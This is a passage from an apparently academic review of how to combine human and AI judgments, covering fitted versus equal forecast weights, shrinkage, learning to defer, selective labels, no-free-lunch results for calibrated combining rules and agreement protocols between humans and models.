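Forecasters have known the formula for the best weight since Bates and Granger published it in 1969, yet plain averages often do better in practice than weights estimated from data. Stock and Watson (2004) named this the forecast combination puzzle. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), Smith and Wallis attributed it in 2009 to the uncertainty in the estimated weights. If the best weights are nearly equal, using a plain average loses little accuracy, while estimating the weights can lose more. Claeskens and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by treating the weights as random from the start. *Forecast combinations* cites Elliott (2011) for the point that even the best weights often improve too little on equal ones to make up for the error in estimating them.

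Equal weights are optimal for two unbiased forecasts that are equally accurate, whatever their correlation. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) argues that equal accuracy is a plausible default when nobody knows who is better. This default suits a panel of similar economists better than a human and an AI, because either the human or the AI is often clearly more accurate. In the running example with a correlation of 0.8, equal weights are a poor choice even when there is no data for estimating the weights.

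Another part of the explanation is that small differences in accuracy are hard to detect. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard tests struggle to distinguish two combinations of the same forecasts, because variation in the forecasts can hide the effect of different weights. A fitted rule can therefore be better on average long before there is enough data to show it. In the running example, suppose an organisation already knows the best weight and wants an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that this weight improves on a simpler rule. At a correlation of 0.5, it needs about 230 new cases to show an advantage over the forecaster alone and about 700 to show one over equal weights. At a correlation of 0.8, it needs about 10,000 to show an advantage over the forecaster alone.

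The right method also depends on the goal. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes combining for adaptation, which aims to match the best individual forecast, from combining for improvement, which aims to beat it. At a correlation of 0.8, about 35 cases give a 95% chance that the more accurate party also has the better record, so adaptation is feasible with far fewer cases than improvement. Qian and colleagues propose a method that treats the simple average as one more candidate forecast. The method can then use the average where that does best, and avoid most of the accuracy loss from estimating weights.

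A less drastic option than choosing between a fitted and a fixed weight is to use a mixture of them, which statisticians call shrinkage:

w = (1 − α)w₀ + αŵ.

The expected extra loss is (1 − α)² times the fixed weight's penalty plus α² times o/n. It is smallest at

α = n / (n + n₀),

where n₀ is the break-even number from before. At break-even, the best mixture is half and half, and its extra loss is half that of either rule alone. The table shows expected losses when α has its best value. The forecaster's own loss is 1.

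| Past cases | Fitted weight, correlation 0.5 | Shrunk towards equal weights, correlation 0.5 | Fitted weight, correlation 0.8 | Shrunk towards equal weights, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.958 | 0.898 | 1.097 | 1.045 |
| 30 | 0.900 | 0.888 | 1.030 | 1.021 |
| 100 | 0.880 | 0.878 | 1.007 | 1.006 |
| 400 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

A designer has to guess n₀ because it depends on w*, which is unknown. The choice of shrinkage target matters more than this guess. At a correlation of 0.8, shrinking towards equal weights leaves the team worse off than the forecaster for hundreds of cases, while shrinking towards a weight of zero would keep the team's loss close to the forecaster's. A sensible target is whatever rule the organisation would use if it had no data.

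### Pooling language models with markets and crowds

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms are a good place to test fitted weights because they supply thousands of human forecasts with known outcomes. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, pooled forecasts from four language models with existing forecasts on 4,974 yes-or-no questions. The existing forecasts came from two markets, two sets of crowd forecasts and, for about a tenth of the questions, statistical models. The language models had no access to these forecasts or to search results.

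Their method imitates what a forecaster could have done at the time.

1. For each question, use only earlier questions whose outcomes were already known.
2. Fit one set of weights to all of these questions and another to those from the same source. The weights must add up to one but may be negative.
3. Shrink the source's weights towards the overall weights, with α = n/(n + 50), where n is the number of known outcomes from that source.
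4. Pool the forecasts and correct the result for past miscalibration.
5. With fewer than 150 known outcomes in total, leave the existing forecast unchanged.

Step 3 uses the shrinkage formula above with n₀ set to 50. Fitting four free weights to the 61 questions about Wikipedia data without shrinkage or a penalty would add about 0.009 to the loss by the o/n approximation, which is more than the pool's gain of 0.004 on those questions.

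| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Best single language model | 0.0946 |
| Existing forecast, corrected for miscalibration | 0.0757 |
| Pool with the same weights for every source | 0.0743 |
| Pool with separate weights, none negative | 0.0739 |
| Pool with separate weights, negatives allowed | 0.0732 |

The pool improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%), although the best language model alone was 25% worse than those forecasts. Using one set of weights for all sources gave more than half of this gain. More flexible methods, including machine-learned ones, scored between 0.0730 and 0.0732, so the simple pool did almost as well.

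The language models helped least where many people had already contributed. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 for the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation and 0.03 for the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, the gain was close to zero. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that large crowds leave less for a model to add, though they note participation does not directly measure accuracy. Independence also mattered, because the value the language models could add fell by about half when they saw the existing forecast first, much as a person adds less after anchoring on an AI's answer.

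The evidence is weaker for new questions. On a separate set of 1,173 questions from late February 2026 onwards, the estimated gain was almost the same size, but its 95% interval included zero. Detecting a gain this small requires a larger test. The models made their forecasts after the events, so they might already have known some answers. Tiwari and colleagues reduced this risk, but could not rule it out, by requiring each model's training data to end at least 31 days before the forecast date. They used fairly small open models without search, so the weights given to these models are a poor guide to how much weight a leading system should get.

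*AIA Forecaster* tested a stronger system that searches the news. The regression used to blend the system's forecasts with market prices, described earlier, kept the weights between 0 and 1. On the first benchmark, where the blend beat both the AI and the market, the AI's estimated weight was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47. If the best weight were 0.12, a weight of 0.33 would do worse than the market alone, because it is more than twice the best weight. The benchmark's 1,610 questions are 322 markets at five dates each, so an interval that treated the questions as independent would be too narrow. On the second benchmark, which had only 76 questions, the interval was wider, from 0.42 to 1.00.

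Another drawback of testing each question with weights fitted to all the others is that later outcomes can influence the weights for earlier questions, which Tiwari and colleagues' procedure does not allow. This probably made little difference with a single weight and hundreds of markets.

A designer can also avoid fitting weights by showing the language model the market price and letting it combine the price with its own forecast. *AIA Forecaster* reports a test of this on market questions, where the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). Without search, a language model scored 0.116 alone and 0.103 with the price, which was still worse than the price alone. With search, the model scored 0.085 alone and 0.075 with the price, which was better than either source. A language model can thus misuse good advice, as people do, and whether it does seems to depend on how much information it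 has of its own.

### Learning which cases to hand over

Deferral needs data too, because the designer has to learn whether the human or the AI is better at each type of case. If the human is right 80% of the time on one type and the AI 75%, with independent errors, it takes about 375 cases of that type for a 95% chance that the human gets more of them right than the AI. A hospital with ten such types of patient would need about 3,750 cases to have that chance for each type.

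Machine-learning methods avoid separate counts by learning a rule over all the features of a case, an approach called learning to defer. It trains a classifier that predicts the answer and a rejector that decides whether to hand the case to the human. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that the optimal rule hands over a case when the human is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's most likely answer.

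Directly minimising the number of errors is computationally hard, so researchers minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag treat "ask the human" as one more possible answer. For each case, the program divides a total score of 1 among all the answers. The surrogate penalises a low score for the true answer and, if the human was right, also a low score for "ask the human".

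Suppose that for a certain kind of patient the probability of disease is 70%, and the doctor is right 80% of the time. The scores that minimise the surrogate are 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 for disease, 0.3/1.8 = 0.17 for no disease and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for asking the doctor. The last score is the highest, so the program correctly hands the case to the doctor.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising the surrogate exactly over all possible functions always gives the right rule, a property called consistency. Consistency rules out surrogates that would lead to the wrong rule even with unlimited data, but a hospital cannot use it to work out how many cases it needs.

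Because real models can represent only some functions, it matters whether the classifier's training takes the human into account. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of patients. The expert diagnoses the larger group perfectly, and the classifier can separate sick from healthy only with a straight line. A classifier trained on all the patients fits neither group. If it is trained together with the rejector, it can fit the smaller group while the rejector sends the larger one to the expert.

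*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) bounds the error added by training the classifier and the rejector separately. The bounds depend on the VC dimension of each class of models, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way, written d_C for the classifiers and d_R for the rejectors. In the worst case for the data and the expert, separate training raises the error rate by at least 1/(d_C + 1). The increase is at most d_R/d_C for a well-chosen pair of classes with these dimensions, but not necessarily for every such pair. With d_C = 100 and d_R = 10, these limits are about 1 and 10 percentage points. The added error falls as the classifier becomes more flexible, because a flexible classifier can do well on all the cases and gains less from specialising.

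Separate training has an advantage when human judgments are scarce. A hospital may have 100,000 X-rays with known diagnoses but only 500 that a particular radiologist has read. With separate training, the classifier can learn from all 100,000, and only the rejector is limited to the 500. Joint training in its basic form uses only the 500 for both. In an experiment with simulated experts, Charusaie and colleagues found that separate training did better than joint training when the expert had labelled only a small part of the data.

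Under their bounds, halving the gap to the best achievable error rate takes about 4 times as many human judgments if the designer can minimise errors directly, and about 16 times as many with Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate, ignoring logarithmic factors. These are upper bounds, so the number actually needed may be smaller.

Choosing which cases to show the human can greatly reduce the number of human judgments needed. Charusaie and colleagues' algorithm first learns where the human makes mistakes by asking only about cases on which the remaining hypotheses about those mistakes disagree. It then trains the classifier and rejector. With this method, halving the target error adds a roughly constant number of human judgments instead of multiplying the total. The proof assumes that some classifier and rejector in the chosen classes together make no errors, and that the features of a case fully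 determine whether the human is right. Neither assumption holds in the clinical studies described earlier, where doctors and AI were often wrong together, so a hospital shouldn't expect savings on this scale.

*Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) brings earlier consistency theory closer to practice by considering guarantees for the restricted class of models that a designer actually uses. One guarantee is that minimising the surrogate finds an error-free pair if the class contains one. Another limits how far a model can be from the best in its class, given how far it is from minimising the surrogate.

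These results bound how much worse the learned rule can perform than the best rule in its class. They do not guarantee complementarity by themselves, because the learned rule beats both the human and the AI only if this gap is smaller than the best rule's advantage over the better of the two. The human must also perform the same on the cases handed over as in the training data.

### Several experts with correlated judgments

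With several experts, the designer has to learn which of them tend to agree. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian model, which starts with rough assumptions about the experts and updates them after each case. Like the fixed weight in shrinkage, these starting assumptions dominate at first and lose influence as cases accumulate.

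The model assigns each expert hidden probabilities for the possible labels and learns how these correlate across experts and with the classifier's stated probabilities. For each new image, the method computes how likely each label is to win a vote among all the experts. As long as the estimated chance of error is above a chosen limit, it queries another expert, choosing the one whose answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty most.

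Kelly and colleagues tested the method on runs of only 250 images. It needed verdicts from an average of 2.55 radiologists per chest X-ray to predict the majority verdict of five without error, compared with 3.16 for an adapted earlier method. It learned quickly when given a 1% error limit, needing 2.56 radiologists per image over the first 50 images and 1.57 over the last 50.

However, these results measure agreement with the experts, not accuracy. If most of the radiologists miss the same faint shadow, a perfect prediction of their vote misses it too. The method saves experts' time, but these results cannot show that people and AI together are more accurate than the experts. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* also models correlation, but evaluates its combined predictions against the correct answers.

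### Outcomes that depend on the decision

So far we have assumed that every past case has a known outcome, but often the decision determines whether anyone learns it. A court can find out whether a defendant would reoffend on release only if the judge releases them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

A rule fitted only to released defendants can be biased. Suppose a judge releases people with high AI risk scores only when she knows something reassuring, such as a new job. High-scoring defendants in the data will then reoffend less often than high-scoring defendants in general, so the fitted rule will give the AI's score too little weight.

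*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) considers experiments that randomize whether the human sees the AI's recommendation in each case. The human still makes every decision. An example with invented numbers shows what such an experiment can establish. Each group has 1,000 defendants, and an error is releasing someone who reoffends or detaining someone who would not have reoffended.

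| | Judge without AI | Judge with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 720 |
| Released and reoffended | 140 | 130 |
| Released and did not reoffend | 560 | 590 |

Let N be the number of people in each group who would not reoffend if released. N is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. Without the AI, the judge wrongly detains N − 560 people and makes 140 + (N − 560) = N − 420 errors in total. With the AI, the total is 130 + (N − 590) = N − 460. The AI therefore prevents 40 errors, whatever N is. N also cancels if one kind of error counts more than the other.

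The comparison with the AI alone is harder. Suppose that in the first group the AI would have released 750 people. The judge released 640 of them, of whom 110 reoffended. The judge detained the other 110, so nobody knows how many of those would have reoffended. If that number is x, the AI alone makes N − 530 + 2x errors. That is fewer than the judge with the AI makes if x is below 35 and more if x is above 35, and x could be anything from 0 to 110 given the data.

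In this example, the experiment establishes augmentation but does not determine whether there is complementarity. Adding more defendants would not help, because outcomes are missing for people whom no judge released. Researchers can only report a range or make further assumptions, for example that people the judge detained are at least as likely to reoffend as similar people she released. The problem disappears if the AI would release only people the judge also released.

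The design also requires that a recommendation in one case does not affect decisions in other cases. A judge who learns from the AI's recommendations may change how she decides without them, and the comparison would then understate or overstate the AI's effect.

### When the AI changes before the data arrive

A combining rule is specific to one AI model, and developers replace their models often. Suppose an organisation switches models every seven weeks and learns the outcomes of five cases a week, which gives it 35 cases per model. At an error correlation of 0.5, a fitted weight would overtake equal weights in the fifth week. At 0.8, the 324 cases needed to beat the forecaster would take 65 weeks to collect and span more than nine models. If each case takes five weeks to resolve, only the 10 cases from a model's first two weeks will have outcomes before the next switch.

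If the organisation kept the forecaster's original predictions, it can run the new model on old cases. For forecasts of public events, this works only if the model did not learn the outcomes in training. Each new model usually has more recent training data, so fewer old questions remain usable. Search tools can also reveal outcomes. *AIA Forecaster* estimates that about 1.65% of its system's search results contained information from after the forecast date, despite precautions. The paper's checks suggest this barely affected the system's score. A larger leak would make the AI look more accurate than it is, and the combining rule would then give it too much weight.

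The previous model's weight is another useful starting point. Suppose a new model reduces the standard deviation of the AI's errors from 1.2 to 1, while the correlation stays at 0.5. The best weight on the AI rises from 0.32 to 0.5, and the lowest possible loss falls to 0.75. The old weight gives a loss of 0.78, well below the loss of 1 for the human or the AI alone. A weight fitted only to the new model's cases would need about 24 cases to do better than the old weight, and until then it would help to shrink the fitted weight towards the old one.

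When conditions change without warning, a rule can adapt by relying only on recent cases. Kelly and colleagues tested this with images that suddenly became noisier halfway through a run. Their method used only the latest 50 images, and after the change it consulted more experts until it had adapted. But a weight fitted to the latest 50 cases has an extra loss of about o/50, which does not shrink as more cases arrive. At a correlation of 0.5, this loss is 0.017, a small part of the available gain of 0.129. At 0.8, it is 0.020, more than six times the available gain, so a forecaster who used such a rule would never do better than working alone.

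## Guarantees when the AI's accuracy is unknown

An organisation that switches to a new AI model often has to choose a combining rule before it knows how accurate the model is. It can still look for a rule that is safe under every joint distribution it considers possible. If it assumes only that the human and the AI are calibrated, almost no rule that combines their judgments is safe. If it also knows how the AI's forecasts relate to the human's, a safe rule exists under a condition that is often hard to meet.

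### A fixed rule for calibrated probabilities

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider yes-or-no questions on which two or more parties each give a calibrated probability. They define a combining rule as any deterministic formula that turns these probabilities into a yes or a no. They call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party under every joint distribution that keeps the parties calibrated. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity.

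They prove that every reliable rule follows the same party in every case, except possibly when another party is certain (gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%). If the party it follows gives exactly 50%, the rule must break the tie the same way every time, with the same exception. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident party are therefore all unreliable.

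The proof shows how to build a counterexample for any other rule. The following 180 patients are one such counterexample for a doctor and an AI.

| Group | Patients | Sick? | Doctor's probability | AI's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| 2 | 10 | No | 67% | 0% |
| 3 | 60 | No | 0% | 25% |
| 4 | 20 | Yes | 25% | 67% |
| 5 | 10 | No | 0% | 67% |
| 6 | 60 | No | 25% | 0% |

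The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives 30 patients a 67% chance of being sick, and 20 of them are. The doctor gives another 80 patients a 25% chance, and 20 of them are sick. The AI's record is the same. If each works alone and diagnoses everyone above 50% as sick, each makes 30 errors.

Suppose the team follows the more confident party, the one whose probability is further from 50%. In groups 1 and 4, that is the party giving 25%, so the team misses all 40 sick patients. Averaging the two probabilities gives these patients 46%, so it misses them too. Both rules do worse than either party alone. Yet someone who knew the joint distribution would make no errors, because only sick patients get 67% from one party and 25% from the other.

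The general argument has four steps.

1. If a rule does not always follow the doctor, it contradicts the doctor for some pair of probabilities, here 67% and 25%. Create a group with this pair in which the rule's answer is wrong (group 1).
2. For each party, add a group with the opposite outcome that this party cannot tell apart from group 1 but the other party can (groups 2 and 3). Choose the sizes so that both parties are calibrated.
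3. In these three groups, the doctor errs only on group 2, which is smaller than group 1, so the rule does worse than the doctor. The AI errs only on group 1, where the rule errs too, so the rule does no better than the AI.
4. Do the same for a pair on which the rule contradicts the AI (groups 4 to 6), and merge the two sets of patients. The rule now does worse than both.

In an earlier calculation, following the more confident of two equally accurate parties always helped unless their signals were perfectly correlated. That result is consistent with the theorem because the calculation assumed normally distributed signals, which rule out patterns like the one in the table. The theorem shows that harmful joint distributions exist for each rule, but not that they are common.

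The result also depends on the loss. Peng and colleagues point out that under squared error, the average of the two probabilities is never worse than the worse party. In the example, the average has a mean squared error of 0.088, against 0.120 for each party alone. However, it leads to more wrong diagnoses, because it moves the probabilities for the sick patients to just below 50%.

The exception for certainty allows a modest form of teamwork in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct mistakes it is certain about. High confidence is not enough, because even a calibrated AI can be wrong every time it disagrees with the doctor. For example, an AI could give 1,000 patients a 95% probability of disease when 950 of them have it, and the doctor could disagree only about the 50 who are healthy.

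Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of extra information that make better guarantees possible. The first is knowing that the human's and the AI's evidence is independent among the sick and among the healthy. If the base rate is also known, their two estimates determine the correct combined probability. For example, with a base rate of 10%, two independent estimates of 40% imply an 80% probability of disease, because each party's evidence multiplies the odds by six. The second is data on how the human's judgments, the AI's judgments and the outcomes are related, which deferral methods and fitted weights use. Peng and colleagues see more promise in learning from data, because nobody can usually ensure that a human and an AI judge independently.

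### When only the AI's link with the truth is unknown

Byun and Wilder assume that much less is unknown. In their main model, the truth and both forecasts are normally distributed, and the user knows all the variances and covariances except the AI's covariance with the truth. They reason that forecasts are easier to collect than outcomes. A scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of hundreds of experiments and compare its answers with their own, but must run the experiments to find out who was right. The user must still know how well the human's forecasts track the truth.

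Let Y be the truth, A the AI's forecast and H the human's forecast after a linear recalibration, all measured as departures from their averages. The recalibration makes H the best linear prediction of Y from the human's judgment, so Cov(H, Y) = Var(H). Write c for Cov(H, A). The residual, the part of the AI's forecast that a linear formula cannot predict from the human's, is

R = A − (c/Var(H))·H.

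It is uncorrelated with H, and its covariance with the truth is

Cov(R, Y) = Cov(A, Y) − c.

If the team forecasts H + bR, its expected squared error differs from that of H alone by

b²·Var(R) − 2b·(Cov(A, Y) − c).

A user who knew Cov(A, Y) could choose the best b, and would gain whenever Cov(A, Y) differs from c. If the user knows only that Cov(A, Y) is at least s, they have to choose b for the worst case. When s is greater than c, choosing b = (s − c)/Var(R) lowers the loss by at least (s − c)²/Var(R), and by more if Cov(A, Y) exceeds s. When s is not greater than c, every positive b raises the loss for some value of Cov(A, Y) that the user cannot rule out.

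So a positive weight on the AI's residual is safe exactly when the AI's worst-case covariance with the truth exceeds its known covariance with the recalibrated human forecast. An AI that only repeats H has the same covariance with both, so it does not meet this condition.

Byun and Wilder state the condition in a different form:

γ < s·Var(H|Y)/Var(H),

where s is the lowest possible value of Cov(A, Y), Var(H|Y) is the variance of H when the truth is held fixed, and γ is the highest possible covariance between the two forecasts when the truth is held fixed. This version seems to involve a separate fact about shared errors, but a step in their own proof shows that it does not. Let k = Var(H)/Var(Y), the share of the variation in the truth that the human's forecast explains. Then Var(H|Y)/Var(H) = 1 − k. With the truth held fixed, the covariance of the forecasts is c − k·Cov(A, Y), which is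 highest when Cov(A, Y) is lowest, so γ = c − ks. The condition becomes c − ks < s − ks, or simply c < s.

They emphasise that the user is safe if the AI has some minimum positive covariance with the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with the human's. The simpler form confirms this, because c is then at most ks, which is less than s. It also shows that a guarantee is still possible when the errors have a moderate positive correlation.

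Their condition covers only positive weights, but the simpler form shows that a negative weight on the residual is also safe if the user is sure that Cov(A, Y) is below c. A guarantee is impossible only when the user cannot tell whether Cov(A, Y) is above or below c.

In the running example, suppose the daily temperature varies around its seasonal average with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. Shrinking each predicted departure from the average by 10% recalibrates the forecaster and lowers the loss from 1 to 0.9. At an error correlation of 0.5, the model's covariance with the recalibrated forecast is 8.64, and its true covariance with the temperature is 9.

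| Lowest covariance with the truth the user considers possible | Weight b on the residual | Guaranteed loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 8.8 | 0.13 | 0.879 | 0.827 |
| 9.0 | 0.29 | 0.794 | 0.794 |

To gain anything, the user must be sure that the correlation between the model's forecasts and the temperature exceeds 0.891. The true correlation is 0.928, so the user can gain only if their uncertainty about it is small. At an error correlation of 0.8, the threshold would rise to 0.925.

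The guaranteed gain depends heavily on the choice of formula. For rules of the form H + bA, which add a multiple of the AI's whole forecast, Byun and Wilder derive a largest guaranteed gain of (s − c)²/Var(A). With a lower limit of 8.8, that is only 0.002. Adding a multiple of the residual instead guarantees 0.021, because the residual varies much less than the forecast.

A lower limit on the covariance can come from a belief about the AI or from a few past outcomes. A user with past outcomes could take the lower end of a 90% interval for the residual's usefulness as the worst case, but the guarantee would then have the usual chance of error that comes with an estimate. In the example, getting a lower end above zero in about half of all samples takes 20 cases when the error correlation is 0.5 and about 970 when it is 0.8.

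The rule is compared only with the human alone, so it guarantees augmentation but not complementarity. Suppose the user plans for a covariance of 8.8 but the AI turns out to be excellent, with a covariance of 9.5. The cautious rule lowers the loss from 0.90 to 0.70, but the AI's forecast alone would have a loss of 0.44. An organisation that could have used the AI alone would have lost accuracy by using the cautious rule.

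### Yes-or-no decisions and other distributions

In a second model, the user decides whether to invest in a project, for example by running an experiment. The project succeeds if Y exceeds a threshold. Success is worth 1, and investing costs a known amount between 0 and 1. The user should invest when the probability of success is at least the cost.

Adding a cautious multiple of the residual to the forecast is no longer enough, because the probability depends on both the expected value of Y and the uncertainty around it. Suppose success means that Y exceeds a threshold of 0. If the human's forecast is −0.6 with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of success is 27%. A slightly encouraging signal from an informative AI might raise the expected value to −0.55 but reduce the standard deviation to 0.8, which would lower the probability of success to 25%.

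Byun and Wilder handle this by calculating bounds that hold on the probability for every covariance the user considers possible. The rule overturns the human's decision in only two situations.

- It invests if the residual is positive, the cautious forecast is at or above the threshold, and the lower limit on the probability is at least as high as the cost.
- It declines if the residual is negative, the cautious forecast is below the threshold, and the upper limit on the probability is no higher than the cost.

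If the human's forecast is −0.4, the probability of success is 34%, and the human alone would invest. If a negative residual moves the cautious forecast to −0.6, the probability is at most 27%, and the rule declines. Under the same condition as before, this rule is never worse than the human alone, and strictly better if the AI is more useful than in the worst case. The rule can miss worthwhile projects because, at a cost of 0.3, it overturns a decision not to invest only when success is at least 50% likely.

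A third version drops the assumption of normal distributions. Each forecast is an increasing function of the truth plus an error that does not depend on the truth. The user needs to know that, apart from error, the AI's forecast rises by at least some amount k > 0 for each unit increase in the truth, and that the AI's average error does not rise as the human's error rises. The residual is the AI's forecast minus its average value given the human's forecast.

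Among cases where the human gives the same forecast, the human's error is lower when the truth is higher, so the AI's error is on average no lower. The AI's forecast therefore rises with the truth in these cases, and the residual contains information the human lacks. Byun and Wilder prove that the residual's covariance with the truth is at least k times the average uncertainty (the variance of Y) remaining after the human's forecast, so some positive weight is always safe. Independent errors satisfy the second requirement. For positively correlated errors, this version gives no guarantee, although one might still exist.

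### Tests with language models

Byun and Wilder tested how often language models meet these conditions. One dataset came from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, and contained 7,383 expert forecasts on 181 questions. The other contained human predictions of effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments. GPT-5 made the AI forecasts for the first dataset and GPT-5-mini for the second. Byun and Wilder used an ordinary prompt and several prompts meant to make the model's errors differ from people's. One of these told the model to predict and correct the human error, and another asked for a deliberately unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters.

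| Mean squared error | ForecastBench, ordinary prompt | ForecastBench, contrarian prompt | Surveys, ordinary prompt | Surveys, contrarian prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |
| Human, recalibrated | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.00524 | 0.00524 |
| AI | 0.451 | 0.216 | 0.0285 | 0.0351 |
| Cautious combination | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.00510 | 0.00490 |
| Error correlation | 0.963 | 0.498 | 0.216 | −0.338 |

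On ForecastBench, recalibrating the human forecasts cut their error by 70%, and adding the AI's forecast then made no difference. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and dataset, the contrarian prompt on the surveys, made the error correlation negative. Byun and Wilder conclude that prompting does not reliably make an AI complement people, and that developers would have to train models to do so.

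The survey results are more encouraging than this conclusion suggests. With the ordinary prompt, the errors were positively correlated, but the combination still had an error 2.7% below that of the recalibrated human forecasts. Among the prompts with a reported error, the contrarian prompt made GPT-5-mini the least accurate but gave the best combination, 6.5% better than the human forecasts. This fits the theory that the AI's value depends on its residual, not on its accuracy alone. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these gains, which could be due to chance because there were only 43 experiments.

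Two results cast doubt on the ForecastBench figures. The prompts asked for probabilities between 0 and 1, and on that scale always answering 50% gives a mean squared error of 0.25 on yes-or-no questions. The human experts' reported error is twice that, whereas even the untrained individuals in the Good Judgment Project scored 0.19 on their questions. The paper does not state its error scale or explain the high value. Asking GPT-5 for an unreasonable forecast more than halved its error, which is also odd. Both results could occur if the analysis matched some forecasts with the wrong outcomes or reversed the coding of some outcomes, but the paper gives no way to check.

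The recalibrated error of 0.154 may not reflect skill either. If 19% of the questions resolved as yes, someone who forecast 19% for every question would have the same error.

The correlation of 0.963 is also weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it looks. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, both errors on a yes-or-no question contain the same 0 or 1, which makes them move together. Suppose two forecasters give unrelated random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and half the events happen. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.96. The theory uses the covariance with the truth held fixed, which is zero in this case. The survey experiments have less of this problem because effect sizes are not limited to two values.

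A further test supports the premise that users often don't know the joint distribution. Byun and Wilder fitted a linear combination of human and AI forecasts to all topics except one and applied it to the topic left out. For survey experiments on immigration attitudes, the error was 0.0029, compared with 0.0005 for a combination fitted to that topic. For experiments on agenda setting, the two errors were almost equal. A user could not easily have predicted which topics would have the larger errors. Both language models date from 2025, so the correlations may be different for newer models.

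### Reaching agreement by exchanging predictions

All the rules so far combine one judgment from each party. Another approach, which goes back to Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem, lets the human and the AI respond to each other until they agree. The theorem assumes two people who start from the same prior beliefs and update them perfectly. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. Later work showed that exchanging probabilities back and forth is enough to bring them to agreement. Real people do not share a correct prior or update perfectly, so the theorem has little bearing on doctors and AI systems.

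*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the requirement of perfect rationality with a weaker one that anyone can check against past outcomes.

1. The AI model gives a prediction between 0 and 1, based on the data it has.
2. The human sees it and gives a prediction.
3. If the two differ by less than a chosen tolerance ε, the exchange ends.
4. Otherwise the model gives a revised prediction, the human responds, and so on.
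5. After the exchange, both parties learn the outcome before the next case.

Both parties must be conversation-calibrated. For example, among all cases in which the model last predicted 30% and the human then answered 50%, half must turn out to be positive. For every pair of predictions and in every round, the share of positive cases must match the latest prediction, whether the human or the model made it. In practice, the match need only be approximate, with similar predictions grouped together.

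The no-free-lunch theorem lacks this information, because it only assumes that each party is calibrated on its own, not conditional on what the other party has said. In the example with 180 patients, the AI gives a patient in group 1 a 25% probability of being sick. The doctor would have said 67%, but knows from experience that this combination occurs only in sick patients and answers 100%. The AI then also moves to 100%. With this exchange, the pair diagnoses all 180 patients correctly.

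Agreement comes quickly because each round of disagreement lowers the prediction error. Suppose the human's reply v differs from the model's last prediction v′ by at least ε. Because the human is conversation-calibrated, the average outcome in such cases is v, so replacing v′ with v lowers their mean squared error by (v − v′)², which is at least ε². While at least a share δ of all cases is unresolved, each round lowers the average error over all cases by at least ε²δ. This error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. Collina and colleagues allow for imperfect calibration and prove that, if the series of cases is long enough, all but a share δ of them reach agreement within 2/(ε²δ) rounds.

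The parties need at most 2,000 rounds to come within 10 percentage points of each other in 90% of cases. By the same argument, perfectly calibrated parties need at most about 100 rounds if the model's first predictions have a mean squared error of 0.1. That is still far more than any doctor would tolerate, but it is a limit for the worst case. Real exchanges could be much shorter, and three rounds were enough for the patients in group 1.

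In an alternative version, the human gives actions instead of numbers. A doctor might answer "order a scan" or "discharge", and the exchange ends when, by each party's estimate, the other's choice is nearly as good as its own. The limit falls to about 1/(εδ) + 1 rounds, or 101 in the same example, with ε now measured in utility on a scale from 0 to 1. The calibration requirement is also easier to meet, because the parties' underlying predictions need to be right on average only for each pair of recommended actions.

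### What the guarantee covers and what it asks of people

The final predictions have a lower mean squared error than both the model's first predictions and the human's first predictions, and the advantage grows with the number of rounds. This does not guarantee complementarity, because the human gives the first prediction after seeing the model's. Suppose a doctor alone has a loss of 0.10, a calibrated model has a loss of 0.15, and the doctor repeats the model's prediction. The doctor is then conversation-calibrated, and the two agree at once, with a loss of 0.15. Conversation calibration therefore does not prevent the doctor from anchoring on the model and losing what he or she knows. If the doctor went first, the doctor's unaided judgment would be one of the baselines, but the model's unaided prediction would no longer be one.

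The parties can also agree without having pooled their information. Suppose half of patients take one drug, half take another, independently of the first, and patients have a reaction when they take exactly one of the two. The doctor knows only whether a patient took the first drug, and the AI knows only whether the patient took the second. Both put the probability of a reaction at 50% and agree immediately, although together they could predict every reaction.

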